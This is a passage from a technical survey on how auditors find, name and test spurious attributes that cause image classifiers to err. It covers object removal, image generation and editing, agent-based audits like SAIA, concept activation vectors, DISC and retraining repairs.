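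*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021) traced the rejections to hair and make-up, but suggested that false matches might be more common among women because women's faces are inherently more alike. Beards, which had been easy to overlook, offer another explanation, since they make men's faces look more varied.

Bhatta and colleagues' software wrongly detected facial hair on 19 of 100 clean-shaven white men and 68 of 100 clean-shaven Black men. But it missed facial hair on only 3 of 200 white men and 1 of 200 Black men who had it. These errors made the clean-shaven group smaller but put few men with facial hair into it, so they did less harm than random errors would have.

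However, Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that the attribute itself influences. If a water background makes a bottleneck model overestimate a bird's size, comparing only birds with the same *predicted* size would hide the effect of the water. Matching on the bird's real size is safe, because the background can't change it.

### How names go wrong

Attributes often occur together, as flowers and small ants do in the example. Gender classification software is a documented case. On a benchmark of parliamentary portraits, commercial systems made the most errors on women with dark skin, which made "dark skin" an obvious name for the error slice. Almost no light-skinned women in these portraits had short hair, so hair length could also have explained the errors. When Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own on matched, generated faces, errors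 on women rose with shorter hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. They warn that earrings, which they did not measure, may be another confounder.

An experiment on real photographs supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that Muthukumar changed only the skin type in the same kind of portraits and found a minimal effect on an open-source classifier. The commercial systems could behave differently. Even if they misclassified women because of their hair, those women were no better off. The disparity exists whatever its cause, but the cause matters for how to fix it.

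Some names are too broad. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that proposes an attribute, tests it on generated images and revises it. For a teddy-bear detector, the agent first settled on "educational settings". The detector scored new images highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed the name to "child interaction". Adding an empty classroom to a picture would probably have had little effect on the score.

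A name that is too narrow is harder to catch, because it can pass a causal test. For example, FACTS reported "sunset" for what was probably dim lighting. If a classifier fails in any dim light, replacing a sunset with a bright sky will change its prediction, and "sunset" will look like the cause. The auditor would find the broader fault only by also testing dark photographs without a sunset.

The describing model can also add its own associations. Konforti and colleagues suspect that this produced "native", the keyword for a group of misclassified women, although they didn't trace the word's source. In a clearer case, a captioner described a "cave" around a dark wardrobe. Trying to edit out the cave would expose the mistake, because the image doesn't contain one. A captioner that wrongly reports an "enlarged heart" whenever an image shows a pacemaker is more dangerous, because only a radiologist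 would notice the error.

Bad labels can look like bias too. Kim and colleagues found that bees in ImageNet are often labeled "fly". When a classifier correctly answers "bee" for one of these images, its answer counts as an error, so "bee" describes its errors in the "fly" class very well.

Other errors occur because the images are hard to classify. In the ant example, size is a real cause, since enlarging the ant would change many predictions. But it isn't a spurious attribute, because the classifier may have too few pixels to recognize the ant even if it doesn't associate small insects with another class. The auditor should then look for sharper images or more examples of small ants instead of balancing the backgrounds.

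Size also matters in real classifiers, and it interacts with the background. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and pasted the objects back at different sizes. They used either the object's own background or one from a random other image. For objects in the centre of the picture, a standard ResNet-50 classifier had these accuracies:

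| Share of the image that the object fills | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |

Shrinking the object lowers accuracy even on its own background. A random background lowers accuracy by 19 points when the object is large (29% of the accuracy on its own background) and by 30 points when it is small (77%). The experiment doesn't fully separate size from background, because a smaller object also leaves more of the background visible.

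In the extreme case, two attributes affect the error rate only in combination. Suppose the ant classifier errs on 50% of images that show both a small ant and a flower, and on 10% of all others. Adding a flower to every image would raise the error rate by 40 points for small ants and not at all for large ones. With 300 small ants in 1,000 images, the average effect is 12 points. An auditor who tested only large ants would conclude that the flower has no effect, and one who looked only at the average would underestimate its effect on small ants. Konforti and colleagues explain some Waterbirds errors by such a combination, a medium-sized bird in front of a lake, but they base this on how often the attributes occur together, not on changing either of them.

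### Removing objects from real photographs

Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, tests whether a model relies on an object by removing that object from photographs. It uses COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. To test whether a tennis-racket detector relies on people, SPIRE takes images that contain both, covers each person with a grey box without hiding the racket, and counts how often the prediction changes. The prediction changed 63% of the time. On unedited photographs, the detector recognised 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. That gap alone could have come from unusual pictures, such as rackets lying in a cupboard, but the removal test compares predictions on the same photograph before and after the person is covered.

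One example also shows why a heat map of the important pixels is a poor substitute for removing objects from the image. The map suggested that the detector wasn't using the person. But the detector missed the racket when the researchers removed the person, and it still reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the person.

The researchers tested about 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training images. In 29 pairs, roughly 1%, removing the second object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. The average over all pairs was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, so the grey boxes alone probably don't explain the 29 high rates. They may explain part of them, since covering a person usually takes a larger box than covering a fork. A stricter control would cover an equally large area elsewhere in the same image.

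Some of the 29 pairs would not have stood out in the training data. People appear in 54% of COCO images and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so a person's presence doesn't help predict whether there is a toothbrush. Yet the detector's toothbrush predictions changed in at least 40% of cases when a grey box covered the person. One possible reason is that the box also hid the mouth or hand, which could be real evidence for a toothbrush. In other pairs, the two objects seldom appear together. Cats and ties are one example, and the detector's predictions for ties depended on whether a cat was present.

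The attributes an auditor tests should turn out to be causes more than 1% of the time, because they already go with errors, whereas SPIRE tested every common pair. SPIRE also took its names from COCO's annotations, so the 1% doesn't measure how often names from a captioner or a language model are causes. The test works only on things that someone can outline and remove, so it can't be applied directly to dim light or to the size of an ant.

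### How many machine-generated names survive

Nobody appears to have measured, across image classifiers, how often a machine-generated name passes such a test on real photographs, though some individual names have passed. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe what sets images apart, without any class labels. On photographs of skin lesions, its descriptions picked out coloured calibration patches, which in this dataset appear with benign lesions. When the researchers added a patch to images of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right, the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. This name clearly passes the test, but the patches were already a well-known flaw of the dataset, and one name isn't enough to estimate how often names pass.

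Rates do exist for text classifiers. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might mislead a classifier, such as a negation in the second of two sentences. They kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label, then had another model rewrite the texts to remove each pattern but keep the meaning. A pattern passed this test if removing it clearly lowered the classifier's probability for the linked label.

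| Task | Classifier | Patterns that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | BERT | 9 of 10 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | RoBERTa | 6 of 10 |
| Is a comment toxic? | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 of 10 each |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | BERT | 0 of 5 |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | BERT | 0 of 8 |

RoBERTa did not rely on three patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data, so a name that correctly describes what one model relies on may not fit another. The strength of a pattern's link to the label was also a poor guide to whether a model used it. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the odds of being a contradiction, yet neither model relied on this pattern.

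The high rates are probably somewhat inflated, because when a text contained several patterns, the rewriting usually removed them together, and each could be credited with the others' effects. Still, 9 of the 10 toxicity patterns passed a stricter test for BERT that removed one pattern at a time. The zeros arise because words such as "wonderful" are associated with positive reviews through the opinion they express, which is what the classifier is supposed to detect. A rewrite that preserves that opinion leaves the classifier plenty of other evidence.

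## Generating and editing images to test a named attribute

An auditor can test whether a named attribute causes errors by making a second version of an image, such as the same ant without the flower, and comparing the audited model's outputs on the two.

A text-to-image model can generate new pictures from two descriptions, one with the attribute and one without it, but anything the descriptions leave open, including the size of the ant, can also vary. An editing model can instead alter an existing picture, which keeps more of it fixed.

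Editing also needs fewer images than generating separate sets. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right before an edit and 82 right after it, with nine predictions changing from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If the edit made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If the classifier had the same accuracies on two separate sets of 100 generated images, a gap this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

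### Generating, captioning and generating again

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use generated images both to find names and to test them. Their loop has five steps:

1. Imagen, a text-to-image model, draws a class from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier's error rate on these pictures is the baseline.
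2. The researchers group the errors by predicted class and visual similarity.
3. A captioner, Flamingo, describes the images in each group in short sentences.
4. Imagen draws new pictures from each caption. A caption is a candidate name if the error rate on them exceeds the baseline.
5. The researchers shorten the caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives, so that "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower".

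The fourth step guards against the problem Johnson and colleagues found, where a name fits the collected failures but doesn't predict new ones. The loop produced these results for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. An error counts only if none of the classifier's top three guesses was the right class or a closely related one.

| Prompt | All errors | Mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | bee: 0.0014% |
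| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee: 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chain-link fence: 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chain-link fence: 1.73% |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard: 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.0032% |

A flower in the picture makes the classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but its overall error rate rises by only 3.6 percentage points, and that mistake accounts for a fifth of the rise. Imagen's pictures are also unusually easy to classify. The classifier's error rate was 8% on ImageNet's test photographs of flies, so a flower could have a larger effect on real photographs.

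Some of the images meant to show flies may not have shown flies. When Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 generated images, 1.45% showed something from the wrong family of objects, twice the 0.72% in the table. A generator trained on web pictures might well draw a bee when the prompt mentions a flower, and a classifier that answers "bee" would then be right. The inspected images covered 200 classes, apparently without added attributes, so they don't show whether this happened with the flies.

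The pattern also appeared with other generators. With DALL·E 2, the classifier mistook none of 30 flies for bees without the flower and nine of 30 with it. With Stable Diffusion, adding the flower raised errors on flies only from one to two, but adding a net raised errors on crayfish from four to 16. In real photographs from Google Image Search, with 30 in each group, the number of flies mistaken for bees rose from zero to two and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four. The photographs are weak evidence, since even if the flower had no effect, two errors among 60 images would both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time.

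A larger check used 36 other pairs of classes, up to 100 search results per prompt and five classifiers. In six pairs, the predicted mistake was more common with the attribute. For example, the classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% when the robins were in flight. In the other 30 pairs, the mistake never occurred, with or without the attribute, so the search results neither confirm nor refute those names.

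The loop can also settle on one attribute and miss another that causes more errors. It proposed a green background for Persian cats, but cats walking in snow were misclassified as snow leopards five times as often, and the overall error rate reached 8.15%. Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow, so the captions of misclassified images were unlikely to suggest it.

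### The empty plates

Generated images of a class can differ from the training data in ways that look like an effect of the attribute being tested. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the resulting pictures right. This low accuracy can't be attributed to the grass alone, because ImageNet's plates usually have food on them and nearly all the generated plates were empty.

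They corrected this with Textual Inversion, which adds a new word to an image generator's vocabulary without retraining the generator. It searches for a text vector that makes the generator reproduce a given set of pictures, here the training images of one class. The auditor can then use the new word in any prompt, such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass". On plates generated this way, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% in the grass, and to 6% when the prompt specified empty plates. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the results again suggested that emptiness was the main cause.

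"Grass" was therefore a real cause, but its effect was much smaller than the first test suggested. A baseline from the same generator would probably have exposed the mistake. Stable Diffusion drew empty plates even when the prompt didn't mention grass, so accuracy would presumably have been low on those baseline images as well.

Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to discard generated pictures that lack the object or the attribute. To pass, a picture had to match the class name at least as well as the weakest fifth of real validation images. About 80% of the pictures set in grass passed, and 60% of those set in water. Crowd workers confirmed that the filter removed many bad pictures. It may also remove odd views of the object that are valid but hard, which would make the audited model look more robust than it is.

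### Changing one aspect of a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model rewrites one aspect of the caption (the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture). Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption. To preserve the rest of the photograph, *LANCE* finds the starting noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the original. It also reuses part of the original's attention pattern, which links regions of the picture to words. It keeps an edit only if CLIP's vector for the image has moved in roughly the same direction as its vector for the caption.

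A ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled in one photograph when huskies were pulling it, but not after an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers. To go from edits of single images to named attributes, the method clusters similar edits and looks for those that change the classifier's confidence most.

The researchers tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise by their surroundings:

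| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Redrawn without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| One random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| One chosen aspect changed | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row shows that redrawing alone doesn't reduce accuracy. This is a lenient control, though, because a picture redrawn without an edit stays much closer to the original than an edited one. The random edits change the pictures almost as much as the chosen edits do, and for ViT-B and CLIP they reduce accuracy by more than half as much. Part of the drop for those two models may therefore come from editing itself.

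Some edits also removed the object. Changing a typewriter into a stapler, for instance, leaves no space bar to recognise. Fifteen people rated 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the object was missing from the other 5%, and ResNet-50 had classified four-fifths of those photographs correctly before the edits, the missing objects would account for 4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy it lost.

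Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence most, but raters also found them the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, because some altered the wrong region. The ranking of edit types is therefore less reliable than the result of a single edit that someone has inspected.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

In October 2025, Li and colleagues published SAIA, the agent that narrowed "educational settings" to "child interaction" for a teddy-bear detector. SAIA builds on MAIA, a 2024 agent that also ran experiments on vision models but stopped at its first conclusion.

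In SAIA, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes short programs that combine tools for running the audited model on an image, fetching the 15 ImageNet photographs that model scores highest, generating or editing images, and describing what a set of images has in common. To find out what a suit detector relies on, for example, SAIA can change the suit's colour in a photograph, then put the same suit in an office, and compare the scores. After each experiment, it updates its list of hypotheses.

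Once SAIA settles on an attribute, it tests whether the attribute predicts new results. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the attribute. An image generator produces the images, and the audited model scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. If not, it examines the images that contradicted the prediction and begins another round of experiments. Most runs end after two to four rounds. The limit is ten rounds, which cost about $3.

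Testing SAIA required models known to rely on particular attributes. Li and colleagues assembled 130 such models from existing parts instead of training them. In a bench detector that relies on beaches, one component finds the bench and another checks for a beach. If there is no beach, the detector lowers its score by an amount the researchers can set. The 18 types of reliance cover two sexes, two age groups, five colours, two materials, six settings and the object's state, such as an umbrella being open. About 30 of the models reverse a common association, for example by giving ties a higher score when women wear them.

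GPT-4 compared pairs of descriptions, one from SAIA and one from one of three baselines, and picked the one closer to the truth. When reliance was strong, it picked SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline, where 50% would mean no difference. The lead is modest, but extra attempts alone don't explain it, because one baseline was the best of ten runs of a MAIA-style agent. The comparison is only relative, since GPT-4 had to pick one description even if both were wrong.

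Ten further models relied on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them (80%). In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one (20%). The MAIA-style agent never found both. Five models per group is very few, but there is a good reason for the difference. If either wood or a beach is enough, changing a wooden bench on a beach to metal doesn't affect the result, and neither does moving the wooden bench to a city. An auditor who edits one attribute at a time could therefore conclude that the model uses neither. Testing all four versions, including the metal bench in the city, avoids this mistake.

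SAIA also did worse on the models that reverse common associations, although further rounds still helped. The researchers suspect that the language model's biases limit which hypotheses it proposes. The image generator was biased too, and nearly always drew a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie".

### Artefacts of the generator

A classifier may react to traces left by the image generator, such as odd textures, rather than to the edited attribute. The simplest control is to pass the unedited images through the same generator. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used this control when testing whether vision-language models count the legs in a picture or recall the usual number. They had Gemini redraw the normal animals as well as the ones with extra or missing legs. Suppose accuracy is 90% on original photographs,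 86% on redrawn ones and 70% on edited ones. Redrawing then accounts for 4 points of the drop in accuracy, and the edit accounts for the other 16.

As with *LANCE*, a redrawn image may contain fewer artefacts than an edited one. An equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a cushion, is therefore a stricter control than a redrawn image.

Repeating a test with a second image generator also helps show whether the first one's artefacts affected the result. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit the visual evidence that a model cites for its answer, such as the strings of a racket, and check whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 61% of these tests when Gemini 3 Pro Image made the edits and 60% when FLUX.2 Max did. Artefacts specific to one editor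 therefore had little influence on the overall pass rate, though both editors could produce some of the same artefacts.

The risk is greater when a method searches for whatever edit flips the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that paints masks and textures on faces. These meaningless patterns can also fool the other classifiers that score the edits, so checking with a second classifier is not enough. A person looking at the pictures would notice the patterns.

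### Edits that change more than intended

Generators learn which attributes occur together and tend to change them together. In *LANCE*, turning a woman into a lifeguard also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscle. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method put dark patches on some young women's chins when it made them look old, because older men in the training data more often had beards. If such an edit changes the prediction, the auditor may attribute the effect of a beard to age.

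An edit that follows a classifier that has learned a shortcut can also change hair colour, gender and make-up at once, according to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. The paper proposes breaking the generator's internal representation into separate concepts and changing one at a time.

Ding and colleagues check automatically whether an edit was largely confined to the object it was meant to change. A detector and a segmentation model outline that object, and the edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. If it fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which succeeds for about a fifth of the failures. The researchers exclude any edit that fails again. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one person's judgement of validity in 90% of cases and with another's in 95%, while the two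 people agreed with each other in 87%. Because the rule lets almost 30% of the pixels outside the outline change, an auditor who wants to rule out the background as a cause should set a lower limit.

An outline can't be used to detect a second change within the same region, such as a beard on a face that should only have aged. Annotators for *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, a 2026 study of edited faces, therefore judged whether the person's sex had changed correctly and whether other attributes, including blond and grey hair, had stayed the same. The guidelines allowed make-up to change along with sex, so if a prediction changes after such an edit, make-up could be the reason.

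### Attributes the generator will not draw

Some attributes are hard to produce at all. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label every edited image without knowing what it was supposed to show. An image passed only if both gave the intended answer and found it clear and realistic:

| Edited attribute | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 88.9% |
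| Direction an object faces | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 38.5% |
| Number of legs | 36.4% |

Overall, 510 of 936 images passed. An auditor who trusted the editor would also have tested the model on the other 426, which didn't clearly show the intended change. Where the edit had failed, an unchanged prediction would have looked like evidence that the attribute doesn't matter.

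The problem is worst when the generator has learned the correlation being tested. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that follows the correlations in CelebA. It succeeded in adding a beard to a woman in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 74.8% for an older method that forces the change. The newer generator produces more typical faces, but it is little use for testing whether a classifier relies on the link between beards and men.

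SAIA's instructions warn the language model not to prompt the image editor to "remove" an object and suggest replacing it with something else. An auditor could replace a flower this way, but would then also be testing the effect of the replacement.

The main safeguard is to count the failed edits for each attribute and to draw no conclusion when few usable images remain. A high overall success rate can mislead. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), Qwen-Image-3.0 succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 edits (86.6%), but the instructions had asked a model to pick edits that needed only one local change. An auditor has to test the attribute that the audit produced, which may be harder to edit. The batch cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per successful edit, so an auditor can afford to make many more images than needed and discard the bad ones, although checking them is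 the main expense.

SAIA detects some failures by itself. When Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with blanks, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the pictures or changed the experiment. But blank prompts produce obviously unrelated pictures, and a picture that only lacks a requested beard is easier to overlook.

### When similar models propose, draw and judge

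SAIA's self-evaluation uses the same kind of language model that reached the conclusion. If that model associates teachers with classrooms full of children, its high-scoring prompts may include children even when the stated attribute is only "classroom". The prediction would then succeed for the wrong reason, and SAIA would not run another round. The risk would be lower if a different language model wrote the test prompts and a person compared the two sets of pictures.

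The choice of judge can also change the pass rate. When Ding and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 for picking out the cited evidence and judging the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate fell from 61% to 53% with one image editor and from 60% to 54% with the other. Switching editors changed the rate less. Two people agreed on 88% of 100 tests, and the automatic verdict agreed with each of them about as often, so the judge is usable.

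Real photographs provide a check from outside this circle. Li and colleagues collected photographs with and without the attributes that SAIA had named for CLIP and for YOLOv8, an object detector. The scores below are averages with and without the attribute:

| Model and object | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
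| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

The gap has the same direction in generated and real images in all five cases, but its size differs. The gap for wine glasses almost disappears in real photographs, and the gap for bikers is five times as large. So the generated images were a better guide to whether these attributes matter than to how much. The real photographs don't isolate an attribute's effect either, because they compare different scenes. For the pedestrian detector, SAIA named the presence of a crosswalk, but people on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera and less hidden by parked cars.

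## Selecting a spurious concept from a concept bank and retraining

An auditor can edit the audited model's internal representation of an image rather than the image itself, for example by adding "snow" to the features of a dog photograph and checking whether the prediction changes. This requires a vector that represents snow in the model's feature space. A concept bank supplies such vectors for a prepared list of named concepts, and some methods also use the bank's example images to retrain the model.

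### Building the bank

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built a bank of 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. They extracted each image's features from just before the audited model's last layer, then trained a linear SVM on these features to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the SVM's boundary is the *concept activation vector*. Moving an image's features along this vector raises the SVM's score for the concept. They dropped two concepts whose SVMs were less than 70% accurate on held-out images.

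An accurate SVM can still give a misleading vector. If most pictures of trees also show hikers, the SVM can separate them from the other pictures partly by detecting people. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary vectors with vectors deliberately trained on features that merely accompany a concept. The ordinary vectors often relied heavily on such features despite high accuracy.

Noise is another problem, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026). Suppose a concept raises the first of two features by 1, while changes in brightness raise or lower both features equally. The best classifier subtracts the second feature from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1), even though the concept only moves images along (1, 0). The study describes an alternative, the pattern concept activation vector. For a yes-or-no concept,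 this amounts to the difference between the average features with and without the concept, which is (1, 0) here.

### Which concept would correct the mistake

Abid and colleagues use the bank to find a small change in concepts that would correct a wrong prediction. Let b be the image's features, y its true class and t the model's last layer. Let cᵢ be the vector for concept i, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount seen in the example images. The method chooses the amounts wᵢ that minimise

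loss(y, t(b + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + β ‖w‖

The first term is small when the model classifies the changed features correctly, and the other two keep the changes few and small. Limits on each wᵢ prevent adding a concept the image already shows or removing one it lacks. For instance, if the model mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, "stripes" should get a positive score and "polka dots" a negative one.

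To test the method, the researchers trained 20 classifiers of five animals. In each one's training data, one class always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then explained the errors on 50 images of that class without that object or setting. The planted concept was among the top three for 95% of the images, compared with 2% for randomly chosen concepts. The rate was 4% when they ran the same images through a classifier trained without the planted correlation, so the names depended on what each model had learned.

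A concept with a high score isn't necessarily spurious. For a zebra in fog, the method might recommend more stripes, which are a real feature of zebras. The explanation also depends on which concepts are in the bank. Abid and colleagues tested a pneumothorax classifier, trained only on frontal X-rays, on side views from another hospital. "Lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150 errors they examined. The clinical concepts they had added covered only the view, sex, age and two other diseases, so the explanation could not have listed a missing chest drain by name.

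### Looking for unstable concepts

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISC, a method meant to separate spurious concepts from real features automatically. DISC assumes that a real feature, such as the shape of a cat, matters about equally throughout the data, while a spurious one, such as a bed, matters only in some parts. Its concept bank has 224 concepts, each with 200 images generated by Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues found these images cleaner than those in an existing collection, where pictures of trees often included people.

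DISC looks for unstable concepts in four steps:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier and uses its features and predictions to divide each class into two or three clusters.
2. It combines one cluster from each class into an "environment", such as cats indoors with dogs on benches. It reshuffles the combinations during training.
3. For each environment, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. This shows how training on that environment alone would change them.
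4. It projects each gradient onto each concept vector and measures how much the result varies between environments.

With the usual classification loss, the projection for a class in environment j works out, apart from its sign, as

sⱼ = average of (t − p) × (v · g)

t is 1 if an image belongs to the class and 0 if not, p is the model's predicted probability for the class, v is the concept vector, and g holds the image's features. An image of a cat with a predicted probability of 0.6 and a concept amount of 1 contributes 0.4. Images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing.

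DISC assigns each concept to the class with the highest total score and calls the variance of that class's scores across environments the *concept sensitivity*. Suppose "ear" scores 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28 for cats in three environments, and "bed" scores 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. Both average 0.30, but the variance is 0.0008 / 3 = 0.0003 for "ear" and 0.245 / 3 = 0.082 for "bed", about 300 times as large. DISC would therefore treat "bed", but not "ear", as spurious.

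### Mixing the concept into other classes

To repair the model, DISC blends concept pictures into images of the classes that the concept is *not* associated with:

new image = λ × original image + (1 − λ) × concept picture

The label stays the same, and λ is a random number that averages 0.5. The model therefore trains on images of dogs with a faint bed across them, labelled "dog", so the bed becomes less useful for recognising cats. DISC picks concepts in proportion to their sensitivity. If cats had two concepts with sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02, it would pick the first one 80% of the time. It updates the sensitivities every epoch (one pass through the training data), because a model that stops using one shortcut may start relying on another.

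Wu and colleagues compared DISC with earlier methods on four datasets. In their version of MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. FMoW contains satellite images from five world regions, and ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. The ISIC figures are AUCs, written as percentages, and the others are worst-group accuracies:

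| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| ISIC | 36.4 | 45.5 | 55.1 |

DISC's largest gains over earlier methods are 7.5 points for recognising cats and dogs and 9.6 for skin lesions. The ISIC skin lesion test set reverses the correlations in the training set, so a classifier that relies on them does worse than random guessing, which gives an AUC of 50. DISC removed much of that harm, but its classifier was still barely better than guessing.

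On Waterbirds, DISC did slightly worse than the best earlier method, which used the true group labels. This was even with DISC using those labels to give extra weight to the rare groups. DISC's gain on FMoW is within the variation between runs.

### When instability is a poor guide

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DISC can't identify a bed as spurious if every cat in the training data is on one. The bed then matters as consistently as the cat. Abid and colleagues could find concepts that always accompanied a class in training because they had outside images in which the two didn't appear together.

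DISC can also mistake a real feature for a spurious one. If the clusters separate long-haired from short-haired cats, a concept such as "fur" could get the same uneven scores as the bed. DISC would then blend fur into pictures of dogs and teach the model to ignore a useful feature. Wu and colleagues prove that DISC beats ordinary training under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that real features have the same distribution in every environment, so it doesn't cover this case.

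Choosing the candidate concepts by hand reduces the risk of flagging a real feature of the object as spurious. The hand-picked candidates for Waterbirds included only colours, textures and nature scenes, so DISC could not flag a beak. It could still have flagged "blackness", which is a real feature of some birds.

A name from DISC may also need interpretation. For the skin lesion photographs, the top concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Of seven known artefacts in the photographs, rulers had the strongest link to the diagnosis. The bank had no concept for rulers, so "stripes" evidently stood in for them. An auditor would have to look at the photographs to discover this.

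### Repairs that start from a name

B2T's keywords can supply group labels for training. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to sort the training images by keyword, then applied distributionally robust training, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA and from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds. Training with the true group labels gave 90.0% and 89.9%, so the inferred groups were good enough for training. The results reveal little about individual keywords, however, because Kim and colleagues merged the Waterbirds keywords into "land" and "water" and so did not test whether bamboo matters separately from forest.

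They also used keywords without retraining, by adding them to the prompts of a CLIP-based classifier. On Waterbirds, keywords with positive B2T scores raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, and keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. The choice of keywords clearly mattered, but those with negative scores aren't a neutral control, because they fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones.

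LADDER repairs the classifier separately for each candidate attribute that its language model generates. Ghosh and colleagues label held-out images by whether they match the attribute, select a balanced set and retrain only the classifier's last layer on it. Each new image is then classified by the version whose attribute it matches best. For pneumothorax without a chest tube, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 71.3% for the best of the five other repair methods in the main comparison. On one of two mammogram datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.5%.

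The X-ray result doesn't necessarily confirm the name "chest tube". An X-ray without a tube is a poor match for that attribute, so LADDER may send it to a version balanced for a different attribute. Reporting which version handled the untreated patients would show where the gain came from.

HiBug2 instead adds new training images from the slices with the lowest accuracy. Chen and colleagues added 500 images to the training set of their bear classifier, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. The original HiBug reached 83.2% with the same number of images.

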